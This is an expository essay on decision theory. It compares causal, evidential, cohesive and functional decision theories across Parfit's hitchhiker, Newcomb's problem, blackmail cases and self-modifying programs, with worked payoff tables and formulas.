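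You could bind yourself by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or by signing a contract that would then give all your money to your least favourite political party. This would solve the problem, but the billionaire's agreement forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. Kavka allows that character could help someone who prides himself on never releasing himself from a promise to himself, but stipulates that you are not like that. On Parfit's view, it would be rational to become a person who drinks, if you could, but irrational to drink. A resolute chooser gets the million and a day's illness, and a sophisticated chooser gets nothing.

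Gauthier says you should drink. He imagines you spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth set to release the toxin in the morning. If that were the only way to convince the billionaire, it would be worth a miserable night. Making up your mind to drink achieves the same result without the straps, so he concludes that it must be better still. His opponent can agree that deciding would be better, if you could do it, and still deny that drinking is rational, because someone who has merely decided to drink still has a choice in the morning, unlike someone strapped to the couch.

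Many people who would pay the driver may hesitate to drink the toxin. The billionaire has said that he doesn't care whether you drink, while the driver has been promised her money. If that explains the difference, people are willing to pay partly out of a sense of obligation that the desert case is supposed to exclude. The cases also differ because the scanner detects only tonight's intention, so someone who sincerely intends to drink and then unexpectedly changes his mind keeps the million and stays well. A driver who forecasts what travellers will actually do is more likely to anticipate such a change of mind.

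### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Under Gauthier's approach, an earlier promise or intention gives the agent a reason to act. Meacham's cohesive decision theory requires neither. An agent who follows it does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. Meacham uses the theory to answer a narrower excuse that standard theorists still have after he rejects the Binding Principle. They could say it is unfair to blame their rule for failing to avoid disaster without binding if no rule could, but cohesive decision theory does avoid it.

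The rule ranks *comprehensive strategies*, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. A decision problem here consists of her current credences, her utilities and the acts open to her. The value of a strategy *CS* is

$$\text{CoEU}(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\, iu(w_i)$$

where each *w* is a way the world might be, and *ic* and *iu* are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon stands for conditioning in the evidential version of the rule and for a causal supposition in the causal version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to the problem in front of her.

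In the evidential version, the traveller assesses his strategies with his credences from before the rescue, which make paying far better than refusing. He therefore pays at the cash machine, even though he knows he is already safe. The farmer can make his risky promise too, because by his initial credences keeping it whatever happens is worth 6.4 and the alternative is worth 5. In the causal version, the traveller's answer depends on whether supposing that he follows a strategy also changes the face the driver reads.

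The traveller needs no willpower, and he need not have thought about deserts before he was stranded in one. Meacham considers the objection that the traveller should act on his current beliefs rather than his initial ones. He replies that current beliefs still count, because a strategy can assign one act to a traveller who believes he is in town and another to one who believes he is still in the desert. It is less clear which credences should count as initial. A person's first actual credences seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence.

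Yudkowsky and Soares name Gauthier and Meacham among those who explored similar ideas before them. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Meacham's cohesive decision theory is the closest academic forerunner of this kind of policy choice. Like UDT, it ranks complete plans by prior beliefs. Meacham is more cautious, and allows that some form of standard decision theory may still be the most plausible overall.

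He also admits that his rule has odd results. Under its evidential version, an agent who sees $1,000,000 in one transparent box and $1,000 in the other should leave the $1,000 behind. He also considers an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under this rule she should go, even though she will probably drink.

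## How a causal agent would rewrite itself and where the rewrite falls short

A ring or a contract would give the traveller a new reason to pay but leave CDT in place. Self-modification is more drastic because it replaces CDT. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is also a decision, so an agent can use its present rule to choose its next one. A follower of CDT would compare the effects of keeping CDT with those of giving it up.

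If the traveller can rewrite himself before the driver looks at him, his new procedure will affect his face, and his face will affect what she does. By CDT's own standard, he should therefore stop following CDT. The change is worth $979,010 to him, the same as a contract that guaranteed he would pay.

People can't simply choose to change how they reason, so writers on self-modification mostly discuss computer programs, which can edit their own code and which others can read and copy. In their MIRI report *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) worked out what a program that started with CDT would turn itself into. It would fix some of its weaknesses but refuse to fix others, and might even pay to keep them.

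### A prisoner's dilemma with a copy

In their main example, an agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The two can't communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff. The table gives the agent's payoffs:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Both players run the same deterministic program, so they will make the same choice, and the agent will get 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. But a CDT agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, because nothing the agent does now affects it. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so both players defect and get 1 each.

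The copy doesn't have to be exact. Soares and Fallenstein also mention an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time. Against that opponent, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors average 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperators do better whenever the two choices match more than 75% of the time.

The agent's chances to rewrite itself come at two points in a four-step timeline:

1. At *t* = 1, the agent can rewrite itself.
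2. At *t* = 2, someone copies it.
3. At *t* = 3, the agent and its copy can each rewrite themselves.
4. At *t* = 4, they play.

At *t* = 1 there is only one agent, and the copy will inherit any change the agent makes to its own code. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, both players will cooperate and it will get 2, instead of the 1 it would get if it left its code alone and both defected. The copy's code is a causal effect of the agent's code, so a CDT agent makes the change. It would prefer to defect against a copy that cooperates, for a payoff of 3, but it can't arrange this because the copy will run the same program.

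Suppose the agent misses this chance. By *t* = 3 there are two programs, and changing one has no effect on the other. By CDT's standard, an agent that now made itself a cooperator would get 2*p* instead of 2*p* + 1, so it leaves its code alone. The copy reasons the same way, and they both defect. The copy will make the same decision about its code as the agent, so the possible results are still 2 and 1, as they were at *t* = 1. A follower of CDT ignores this because it can no longer cause the two decisions to match.

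For the agent to get its payoff of 2, the rewrite at *t* = 1 must therefore also stop it from using CDT for later decisions about its own code. If the rewrite only added an instruction to cooperate, both players would delete that instruction at *t* = 3.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the problem as a drifting "optimization target", which is an agent's preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. The agent's preferences stay the same, but at *t* = 1 it imagines a change to its code that the copy will inherit, and at *t* = 3 it imagines a change that the copy won't share.

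### The son of CDT

If an agent that follows CDT could adopt any procedure at all, it would want one that stops this drift. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that at time *t* it should become an agent that always does what a causal evaluation made at *t* would have judged best. In the notation used earlier for CDT, it chooses the policy *π*, a complete plan that assigns an act to every possible observation, with the highest value of

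$$\sum_{s} P_t(s \mid do(\text{adopt } \pi \text{ at } t))\, u(o[\pi,s])$$

Here *P*ₜ stands for the agent's credences at time *t*. The new agent keeps to that policy and never repeats the calculation from a later moment.

This successor is nicknamed "son of CDT". *Son of CDT*, an article on the reference website Arbital, explains how it would handle Newcomb's problem. The successor takes one box if the predictor examined it directly, but takes both if she examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would write. Any agents that the successor creates keep the same cut-off, so their choices also depend on whether the predictor's information comes from after the original agent's rewrite.

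By CDT's standard, writing in the exception for early predictions is worth $1,000, though it looks like a mistake because a good predictor would foresee it and leave the closed box empty. The new code can't change what the predictor has already learned from the old code, and whatever is in the closed box, a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. An agent that can write the exception will therefore do so. If it instead had to choose between keeping CDT and always taking one box, it would usually choose to take one box, since the million it could win from later predictors matters far more than the thousand it would lose to earlier ones.

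The same cut-off determines whether the traveller survives in the desert. Suppose he rewrites himself when he sees the headlights, before the driver stops and looks at his face. His new procedure affects what she sees, so a causal evaluation at the time of the rewrite favours paying. She very probably drives him to town, where he pays.

Now suppose that the driver relies on a brain scan instead of his face. A clinic made the scan last week, and it forecasts what he will do in town with the same 99% accuracy. Because the scan already exists when he rewrites himself, nothing he writes can change the probability *p* he assigns to being rescued. A plan to pay has an expected cost of *p* × $1,000, so he writes himself a plan to refuse. The scan very probably shows that he would do this, and the driver leaves him behind.

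Whether the traveller pays depends on whether his rewrite had any causal influence on the information she uses to decide. The timing of her decision doesn't explain the difference between the two versions, since she decides after the rewrite in both. If she met the rewritten traveller but based her decision on a photograph taken before the rewrite, he would still refuse to pay.

He may not know whether she will look at his face or consult the old scan. Suppose she looks at his face with probability *w*, and he will never find out which she did. Planning to pay saves him an expected $979,010 if she looks at his face and costs him at most $1,000 if she uses the scan, so he should plan to pay if *w* is more than about one in a thousand. If he expects to find out in town, he would write a rule to pay drivers who looked at his face and refuse those who used the scan.

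An agent can't avoid the problem by rewriting itself as early as possible. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. A causal agent would take both boxes even if it could bind itself to any choice, because it could never influence the forecast.

### Plain blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use blackmail to show how someone could take advantage of this. A stock-trading program has become very rich, and a researcher has obtained its source code, which allows perfect prediction of what the program will do. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the program can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the program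 will pay.

Once the virus is out, the program loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses, so a program that follows CDT pays. The researcher can see this in the code and therefore releases the virus. A program that would refuse to pay would never face the demand.

The traveller dies in the desert because he wouldn't pay, while the trading program loses $100 million because it would pay. Both do badly because someone else foresees that, at the last moment, they would choose whichever act has the better effects.

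If the program can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, CDT favours fixing this weakness. The new code will affect the researcher's prediction, so a rule to refuse such demands will prevent the blackmail. Because this saves the program $100 million, it would pay almost that much for the change.

### Retro-blackmail

In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro-blackmail, the researcher already has the program's original source code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the program can install a patch that would make it refuse every such demand. The researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the program will install the patch.

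The program would do best if its original code led it to install the patch. The researcher would foresee this and not use the virus, so the program would lose nothing.

A program that follows CDT, however, thinks of the researcher's prediction as the behaviour of a second program, a simulated copy that runs on the stolen code. It can't affect what the copy does. Its payoffs, in millions of dollars, then look like this:

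| | The simulated copy installs the patch | The simulated copy declines |
|---|---|---|
| The program installs the patch | 0 | −150 |
| The program declines | 0 | −100 |

If the copy installs the patch, the researcher expects the program to refuse to pay and doesn't release the virus, whatever the real program does. If the copy declines the patch, the researcher expects the program to pay and releases the virus. A patched program would then refuse to pay and lose $150 million, while an unpatched one would pay and lose only $100 million. Declining the patch is never worse and may be better, so the program declines it.

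The copy runs the same code, so it also declines the patch. The researcher then releases the virus, and the program pays $100 million. The program declines the patch because of the $150 million loss in the top right cell, but a patched program never incurs that loss, because the researcher is a perfect predictor and the program and its copy therefore always do the same thing.

Suppose someone is about to install the patch and the program can pay to stop it. Let *q* be the program's probability that the copy avoids the patch. In millions of dollars, the program expects to lose 150*q* with the patch and 100*q* without it, so it would pay up to 50*q* to stay unpatched.

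Soares and Fallenstein say that the program might pay $49 million. This assumes that *q* is 1, meaning the program is certain its simulated copy would avoid the patch. They note that the program could consistently believe this, depending on how one draws the causal diagram it uses. If *q* were one half, it would pay at most $25 million, and if it were sure that the copy would accept the patch, it would pay nothing.

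Certainty would be natural here, because the program knows how it reasons and that the copy runs the program's original code. It uses this knowledge to predict the copy, but ignores it when considering what would happen if the program itself accepted the patch. It would lose $149 million, paying $49 million to avoid the patch and $100 million to the researcher, while a program whose original code led it to install the patch would lose nothing.

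Offering the patch sooner wouldn't help. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the program would reject it even before the researcher obtained the original code, because that code was written before the program could change itself. Every successor the program would choose has the same weakness. Only whoever wrote the program could have removed this weakness, by starting it with a different decision procedure.

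### What evidential decision theory would become

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable too, and their evidential blackmail case shows why. The trading program hears a rumour of a scandal at a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance that the rumour is true, in which case it will lose $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether it is true and may then send a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends it only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and the program won't pay. The message explains all this.

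A program that follows EDT pays when it gets the message, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. It pays because, given the message, paying implies no scandal and a $100 million loss, while refusing implies a scandal and a $150 million loss.

Before any message arrives, EDT instead favours refusing to pay. A program that would pay gets the message and pays whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. A program that would refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, so its expected loss is $600,000. An evidential program that anticipated this situation should therefore rewrite itself to refuse.

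An EDT agent would rewrite itself to follow whichever policy looked best when it conditioned on adopting that policy, given what it knew at the time. The cut-off for its successor depends on what the agent had learned by then, so the date of the driver's scan doesn't matter if the traveller hasn't seen the result. Rewriting himself to pay would be good news about last week's scan, because the clinic probably scanned a man who was going to do that. For the same reason, an evidential trading program would install the patch if it were offered before any blackmail.

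| The traveller's situation when he rewrites himself | Successor to CDT | Successor to EDT |
|---|---|---|
| In the desert, before the driver looks at his face | Pays | Pays |
| In the desert, with an old scan whose result he doesn't know | Refuses | Pays |
| In town, already safe | Refuses | Refuses |

The entry for EDT and the old scan depends on whether the traveller learns anything about the scan from his own rewrite. If he knows himself so well that he learns nothing from his own actions, EDT gives him no reason to plan to pay. The evidential version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory avoids the refusal to pay in town by evaluating policies as if the agent did not yet have any evidence.

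### Burgess and Joyce on advice that changes

Some causal theorists see nothing wrong with a rule whose advice changes in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares name two, the philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce. Joyce told them his view in conversation in 2015. Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into the time before the predictor gathers her information and the time after. Beforehand, you can still influence what she will put in the closed box, so you should commit to taking one box. Afterwards you can't, so if you haven't committed, you should take both.

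Joyce says something similar about Rachel, his two-boxer. By the time she chooses, the psychologist has already predicted whether she is the type who takes the money, and "there is nothing she can do now to alter her type." If she could have changed her type before the prediction, CDT would have favoured doing so.

On this view, the agent applies the same standard throughout, and only what it can influence changes. Similarly, advice to book a train seat isn't inconsistent just because it only makes sense before the train sells out.

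A follower of CDT may also pay to undo her own earlier preparations. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes one who expects Newcomb's predictor at 7:30. At 7:00 she pays an assistant $100 to stand by and shoot her if she takes both boxes. At 8:00 she unexpectedly gets a chance to send the assistant away for another $100, and she takes it, even if she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty. She goes home with $800, $200 less than if she had made no preparations.

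Schwarz treats an agent's future acts like another person's and compares such cases to a Prisoner's Dilemma in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. Two players who both defect do worse than if both had cooperated, but neither chose badly, because neither controlled the other's choice. This explains how the woman can lose $200 without making a mistake by CDT's standard at either time. But it doesn't make CDT look any better as a rule for someone who bears the results of both choices.

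Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision procedure rational only if our best theory of action endorses it. They give CDT some credit for showing its own flaws, but think that a theory whose followers should abandon it as soon as possible is a poor candidate for the correct theory. Part of this disagreement is about the word "rational", which Burgess and Joyce apply to single acts, but even if they agreed on the word, the two sides would still disagree about what the woman should do at 8:00.

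### How much the cut-off costs

A causal theorist might accept that the son of CDT has a blind spot but ask how often it would matter. The cut-off matters only if someone acts on information from before the rewrite. Humans have no original source code for a blackmailer to steal. If the traveller had rewritten himself as a boy, few drivers would have a scan from before then, and it would probably be of little use in predicting what he would do as an adult.

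This reply is reasonable for people, but less so for programs. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with a program's original code could put it in such a situation at any later time. So the danger doesn't go away just because the program gets older, although the old code may become a poorer guide once the program has learned a lot.

The blind spot can also harm the agent when nobody is trying to exploit it. The driver with last week's scan only wants to help people who will pay her. The traveller has written himself a rule against paying drivers like her, so she leaves him behind, and he saves $1,000 but dies.

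### Whether instability refutes a theory

Skyrms called a rule self-recommending in a given situation if, by its own standard, it is among the best rules to adopt there. A rule can fail this test without being faulty. In one of Meacham's examples, an agent knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten this by the time she can bet on it. She would do better with a rule that always bets on heads than with her present rule, but only because she will have lost information. Someone who now cares about everyone's happiness but will later care only about money would also prefer to follow a different rule in future, but the problem there is her future values rather than her decision rule.

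Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to learn from evidence in the normal way, keep their values and go on following their rule. CDT and EDT still fail the test in some cases, and he takes this as some reason to look for another theory. The traveller fits Meacham's description. He forgets nothing on the way to town and wants the same things when he arrives, so a defender of CDT can't attribute the failure to memory loss or a change in values.

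Even for agents like these, no theory could recommend itself in every situation. If a mind reader gave a million dollars to anyone who stopped following a particular theory, its followers would have good reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this applies to FDT too. They claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in problems they consider fair, where the outcome depends on what the agent would do and not on why. The desert case is fair in this sense, so a causal theorist can't blame CDT's instability there on a reward for abandoning the theory.

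Stability also does not show that a theory is good. The son of CDT would have no reason to replace itself, because it judges every proposed change by the evaluation made when CDT rewrote itself. It would still pay a retro-blackmailer, and it would still die in the desert if the driver used a scan taken before the rewrite.

The causal theorist has a better defence in Parfit's view of the desert case, which is that paying is irrational but becoming someone who pays is rational. CDT could be right about both. The traveller's reason to rewrite himself would then show only that he benefits from being disposed to act irrationally, as the man in Parfit's robbery story benefited from taking the drug.

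This defence works when the driver looks at the traveller's face after the rewrite, because CDT then favours the disposition that saves the traveller. It doesn't work for the old scan or for retro-blackmail. If we judge dispositions by how agents who have them fare, CDT favours the wrong disposition in those cases, as well as the wrong act. A causal theorist can repeat Lewis's reply to the one-boxers and say that the program never had a chance to avoid the loss, because the researcher already had its code. But then, unless the prediction is still to come, the theorist can no longer say that CDT at least identifies the best sort of agent to become.

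## Functional decision theory and the choice of a procedure's output

A traveller who starts with CDT can rewrite himself to pay a driver who predicts his choice by looking at his face, but he won't write a rule to pay one who relies on a scan from last week. Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to make such rewriting unnecessary. A follower of FDT treats his decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in what he believes, wants and sees, and returns an act. He asks which output would have the best results, given that other people may have worked out the same output in advance. He pays both drivers without first binding himself or changing how he reasons.

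### Subjunctive dependence

If two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are each working out 6288 + 1048, and one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. They match because both compute the same function, even though neither affects the other and their circuits may differ. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use this example, call the relation *subjunctive dependence*. It also holds between a system that computes a function and another that accurately models the first. Occasional errors in either system weaken the match but don't eliminate it.

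A calculator built by aliens who had never heard of us would also display 7336, so the match does not require a shared history, such as engineers on Earth all having learned the same arithmetic.

If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator there displays, the display causes her to write what she does. Her note also depends subjunctively on the sum, because she would have written something else if the calculator had given a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. A calculator in Tokyo may happen to be pink like the one in Paris, but it would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

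The driver in the desert has a model of the traveller, though she isn't a copy of him. In Parfit's version, she also relies on his own prediction, because he works out what he will do in town and his face shows her the answer. Her prediction and his later act both depend on what his decision procedure outputs for the situation where he is safe in town at a cash machine.

A predictor can be accurate without this kind of dependence. In an example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed follower of FDT who knows this takes both boxes, because her eyes would be blue whatever her procedure returned. The present-day predictors that Neal describes exploit statistical patterns in how people choose. Some of them may be more like the eye-colour predictor than like a driver who reads faces,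 and in those cases FDT would agree with CDT.

Philosophers have long made a similar point against EDT with a medical case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows the simplest form of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, since the cancer doesn't depend on a prediction of her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should drop this case because it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires. It is still a useful test, because a follower of CDT would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor examined her but would have no reason to bind herself not to smoke.

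### The formula and its two changes

Yudkowsky and Soares write each theory as a procedure that takes in the agent's credences *P*, a graph *G* and an observation *x*, and returns an act:

$$\text{CDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x\big)$$

$$\text{FDT}(P,G,x) = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

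Here *V* is the utility of the outcome, 𝔼 is its expected value, and "argmax" picks the act *a* with the highest expected value. A graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from one variable to another that depends on it. In CDT's graphs, the arrows represent causal dependence. FDT's graphs also have variables for the outputs of mathematical functions, with arrows to whatever depends on them.

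The underlined expression names one of these variables, the output of the calculation that the agent is carrying out. He needs only a name for this output, not its value, so the self-reference need not be circular. The logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how to build a description that refers to itself in this way.

One difference between FDT and CDT is what the agent imagines setting when he decides. *Cheating Death in Damascus* puts FDT's approach as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." A CDT agent imagines setting his physical act and holds the driver's forecast fixed, because the act doesn't cause it. An FDT agent imagines setting the output of his decision procedure. The act and the forecast both depend on that output, so both change with it.

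FDT also changes what the agent does with an observation. When a follower of CDT sees that he is in town, he conditions on that observation and so rules out every possibility in which the driver left him behind. In FDT's formula, the observation appears only inside the name of the function. The traveller learns from seeing the town that he is choosing his procedure's output for "in town" rather than for "in the desert", but he keeps the possibilities in which he never got there in his calculation.

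He pays only if he makes both changes. If he set the output of his procedure but ruled out having been left behind, he would compare losing $1,000 with losing nothing, and refuse. If he kept that possibility but set only his bodily act, he would also refuse, like a follower of CDT who ignores having reached town. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into the closed box, so setting the output is enough, and the totals are the same as under EDT.

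The formula works only if someone supplies a graph with the right arrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general method for finding those arrows. They also prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy instead of one output at a time, though they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### The desert case on a graph

Arbital gives the traveller's procedure one output for each situation he might be in. His output for "in town" affects the result along two paths:

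- output for "in town" → driver's forecast → ride or no ride → result
- output for "in town" → payment or refusal, if he gets there → result

A follower of CDT intervenes on the payment or refusal, so his choice affects only the last step of the second path. A follower of FDT intervenes at the start of both paths. With the usual figures, he compares these two hypotheticals:

| Output for "in town" | Driver reads him correctly (99%) | Driver misreads him (1%) | Expected result |
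|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | He is rescued and pays: −$1,000 | He is left behind: −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | He is left behind: −$1,000,000 | He is rescued and keeps his money: $0 | −$990,000 |

These are the totals for payers and refusers from the original case, so he pays. The driver's accuracy now matters a great deal, though it plays no part in a causal traveller's calculation at the cash machine. At 99% accuracy, a follower of FDT would pay any fare up to about $989,900, even after the ride, but he would pay nothing if the driver had only tossed a coin.

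It also doesn't matter when she made her forecast. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes subjunctive dependence as "not time sensitive", and allows that a prediction could depend on an agent's decision procedure even if the predictor made it before the agent was born. If the driver relies on last week's scan, the output for "in town" affects the scan just as it would affect his face, and the totals are the same. For the same reason, a trading program that had followed FDT from the start would refuse to pay the retro-blackmailer, with or without the patch. An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy would cooperate at any stage, because one output determines both choices and 2 is better than 1.

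But a recent convert to FDT may not get these benefits. Suppose the traveller followed CDT when the clinic scanned him and adopted FDT on the road. If the clinic foresaw this, its forecast depends on FDT's output. If the clinic predicted only what a follower of CDT would do, its forecast does not depend on FDT's output, and under FDT he should refuse to pay.

### Transparent boxes

The graph for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same shape. The agent's output for "both full" determines what the predictor forecasts, and so whether the second box is likely to hold the million. It also determines what she does if she sees both boxes full.

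To work out the totals, let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty. If her output for "both full" is to take one box, a 99% accurate predictor usually fills it:

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000\,q = 990{,}000 + 10q$$

If her output is to take both, the predictor usually leaves it empty:

$$0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000\,q = 10{,}010 + 990q$$

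Yudkowsky and Soares misprint 10,010 as "110,00". The expression they maximize includes the observation that the box is full, but their formula and totals leave it out. If the agent did condition on seeing the box full, taking both boxes would yield $1,000 more.

One-boxing is far better whatever *q* is. In fact *q* should be 1, because the predictor's forecast concerns only what she would do on seeing both boxes full, so she may as well take the $1,000 when the other box is empty. The totals are then $990,010 and $11,000, which differ by $979,010, exactly as in the desert. The match isn't a coincidence, as becomes clear when we subtract $1,001,000 from every outcome of the box problem:

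| What happens | Desert | Boxes | Boxes minus $1,001,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the benefit and keeps the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| The agent gets the benefit and gives up the $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| The agent doesn't get the benefit | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Subtracting the same amount from every outcome never changes which choice is best, so the two problems are the same for any theory that compares expected utilities. Someone who would pay the driver but take both boxes needs a reason that these figures leave out, such as gratitude.

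### Counting the worlds where the driver left him

According to Arbital, a follower of FDT at the cash machine reasons that if he hadn't chosen to pay, he would have died in the desert. This seems perverse, because he already knows that the driver didn't leave him behind. He is sure that he is in town, but he is asking what would be true if his procedure returned "refuse" for a man in his position. In that case, the driver would probably have foreseen the refusal and driven off. He doesn't hold what he sees fixed while he compares outputs, because it depends on the output he is choosing.

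Soares defends this reasoning against an anonymous critic in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). A perfect blackmailer has to imagine making a demand to predict the victim's response. If the victim would refuse, the blackmailer makes no demand, so refusing an actual demand would contradict the facts of the case. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", meaning that refusing a demand doesn't undo it, but people who would refuse don't receive one. Similarly, a perfect driver imagines the man in town and leaves him in the desert if he would refuse to pay there.

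The critic found it suspicious that an agent should reason about impossible situations. Soares replied that every deterministic agent must do so, because it considers several acts but will perform only one.

With a fallible predictor, no contradiction arises. One refuser in a hundred does reach town, with his life and his $1,000, and followers of FDT sometimes take losses that they can see coming. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which a blackmailer demands $1,000 and refusing would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer always spots someone who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009. An agent who would pay loses $1,000, and one who would refuse loses $900 on average. A follower of FDT therefore refuses even with the demand in her hand, and loses the million. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. (The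 paper prints 0.011%, at which she should still refuse.)

Yudkowsky and Soares deny that FDT involves backward causation. An agent who follows FDT knows that no signal travels from her act to the earlier prediction, but she thinks it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while the output of the function behind it stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this mistake to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

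Schwarz recommends stating FDT more carefully, in terms of what would be true if FDT returned a certain act, not what would be true if the agent performed it. In the blackmail case, refusing looks good under FDT because of situations in which no demand arrives, and in those situations the agent doesn't refuse anything. Similarly, a traveller who dies in the desert never gets to refuse to pay. Stated as Schwarz recommends, FDT isn't just CDT with unusual views about the effects of acts.

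Ordinary causal arrows can represent part of the connection. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) diagrams Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, because the predictor may pick up signs of that theory in eye movements, body language or neural activity. This fits a driver who reads faces. But the traveller's choice at the cash machine can't cause him to have followed a different theory in the desert, so the arrow gives him a reason to adopt a better theory early, not to pay once he is in town. FDT gives him a reason to pay because he intervenes on a function's output, which isn't an event that happens at a particular time.

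### Death in Damascus and on Olympus

A causal theorist can still say that refusing dominates paying. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this assumes the forecast would stay the same if the hitchhiker chose differently, which is the point in dispute. If the forecast changes with his choice, refusing no longer dominates. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares try to show that causal dominance is a bad guide, using cases they hope are less contentious than Newcomb's problem.

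"Cheating Death in Damascus" takes its title from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. In the paper's version, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already predicted which city you will be in, and he is never wrong. You value your life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. If you follow CDT and expect to stay, you think Death will be in Damascus, so you would rather flee. If you expect to flee, you would rather stay. James Joyce's version of CDT resolves this with an equilibrium at which you are 50.05% confident that you will stay. Both options then look equally good, and you may choose either. If you follow FDT, you see that you will die wherever you go, so you stay and save the dollar.

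In the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version of the story, fleeing is free, and for $1 you can buy a truly random coin, which Death can't predict. Deciding by the coin gives you an even chance of survival, worth $499 after the coin's price. Under CDT, Death's location is independent of your choice, so going to whichever city he is less likely to visit looks worth at least $500, and you turn the coin down and die. A follower of FDT buys the coin, because any choice Death can predict is worth nothing to her.

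In Levinstein and Soares's own case, you can go to either city for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If you die there, you get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to you.

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

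Both cities beat Olympus in every column, so a follower of CDT never climbs. But Death will be wherever you are, so you can only get 0 in either city or 500 on Olympus, and a follower of FDT therefore climbs. Levinstein and Soares argue that every standard version of CDT rules out climbing, and the only possible exception they know of is an unusual version by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn that also favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

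These cases seem less open to the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality, because Death comes for everyone. They probably won't persuade a committed causal theorist, though. Schwarz says that most causal theorists don't think CDT goes wrong in Ahmed's coin case.

These cases also don't favour FDT over EDT, because EDT would also have you buy the coin and climb the mountain. To compare the two theories, Levinstein and Soares rely on evidential blackmail, in which a program that follows EDT pays. A program that follows FDT refuses, because its output affects the conditions under which the message arrives but not whether there is a scandal.

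### Precommitment and the value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to pay, it must also be rational to pay predictably without being bound. Binding yourself takes foresight and often money, and a follower of FDT gets the same benefit without either. Unlike a resolute chooser, he doesn't need to have made a plan. In principle he doesn't even need to have made a promise, provided the driver can tell what he would do.

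Parfit would reject the inference, since he thought it could be rational to make yourself do something irrational. The argument also doesn't cover every case in which FDT recommends paying. If the driver were relying on a scan made last week, a follower of CDT who met her now would not bind himself to pay her. The argument from precommitment therefore can't show that he should pay, although under FDT he should.

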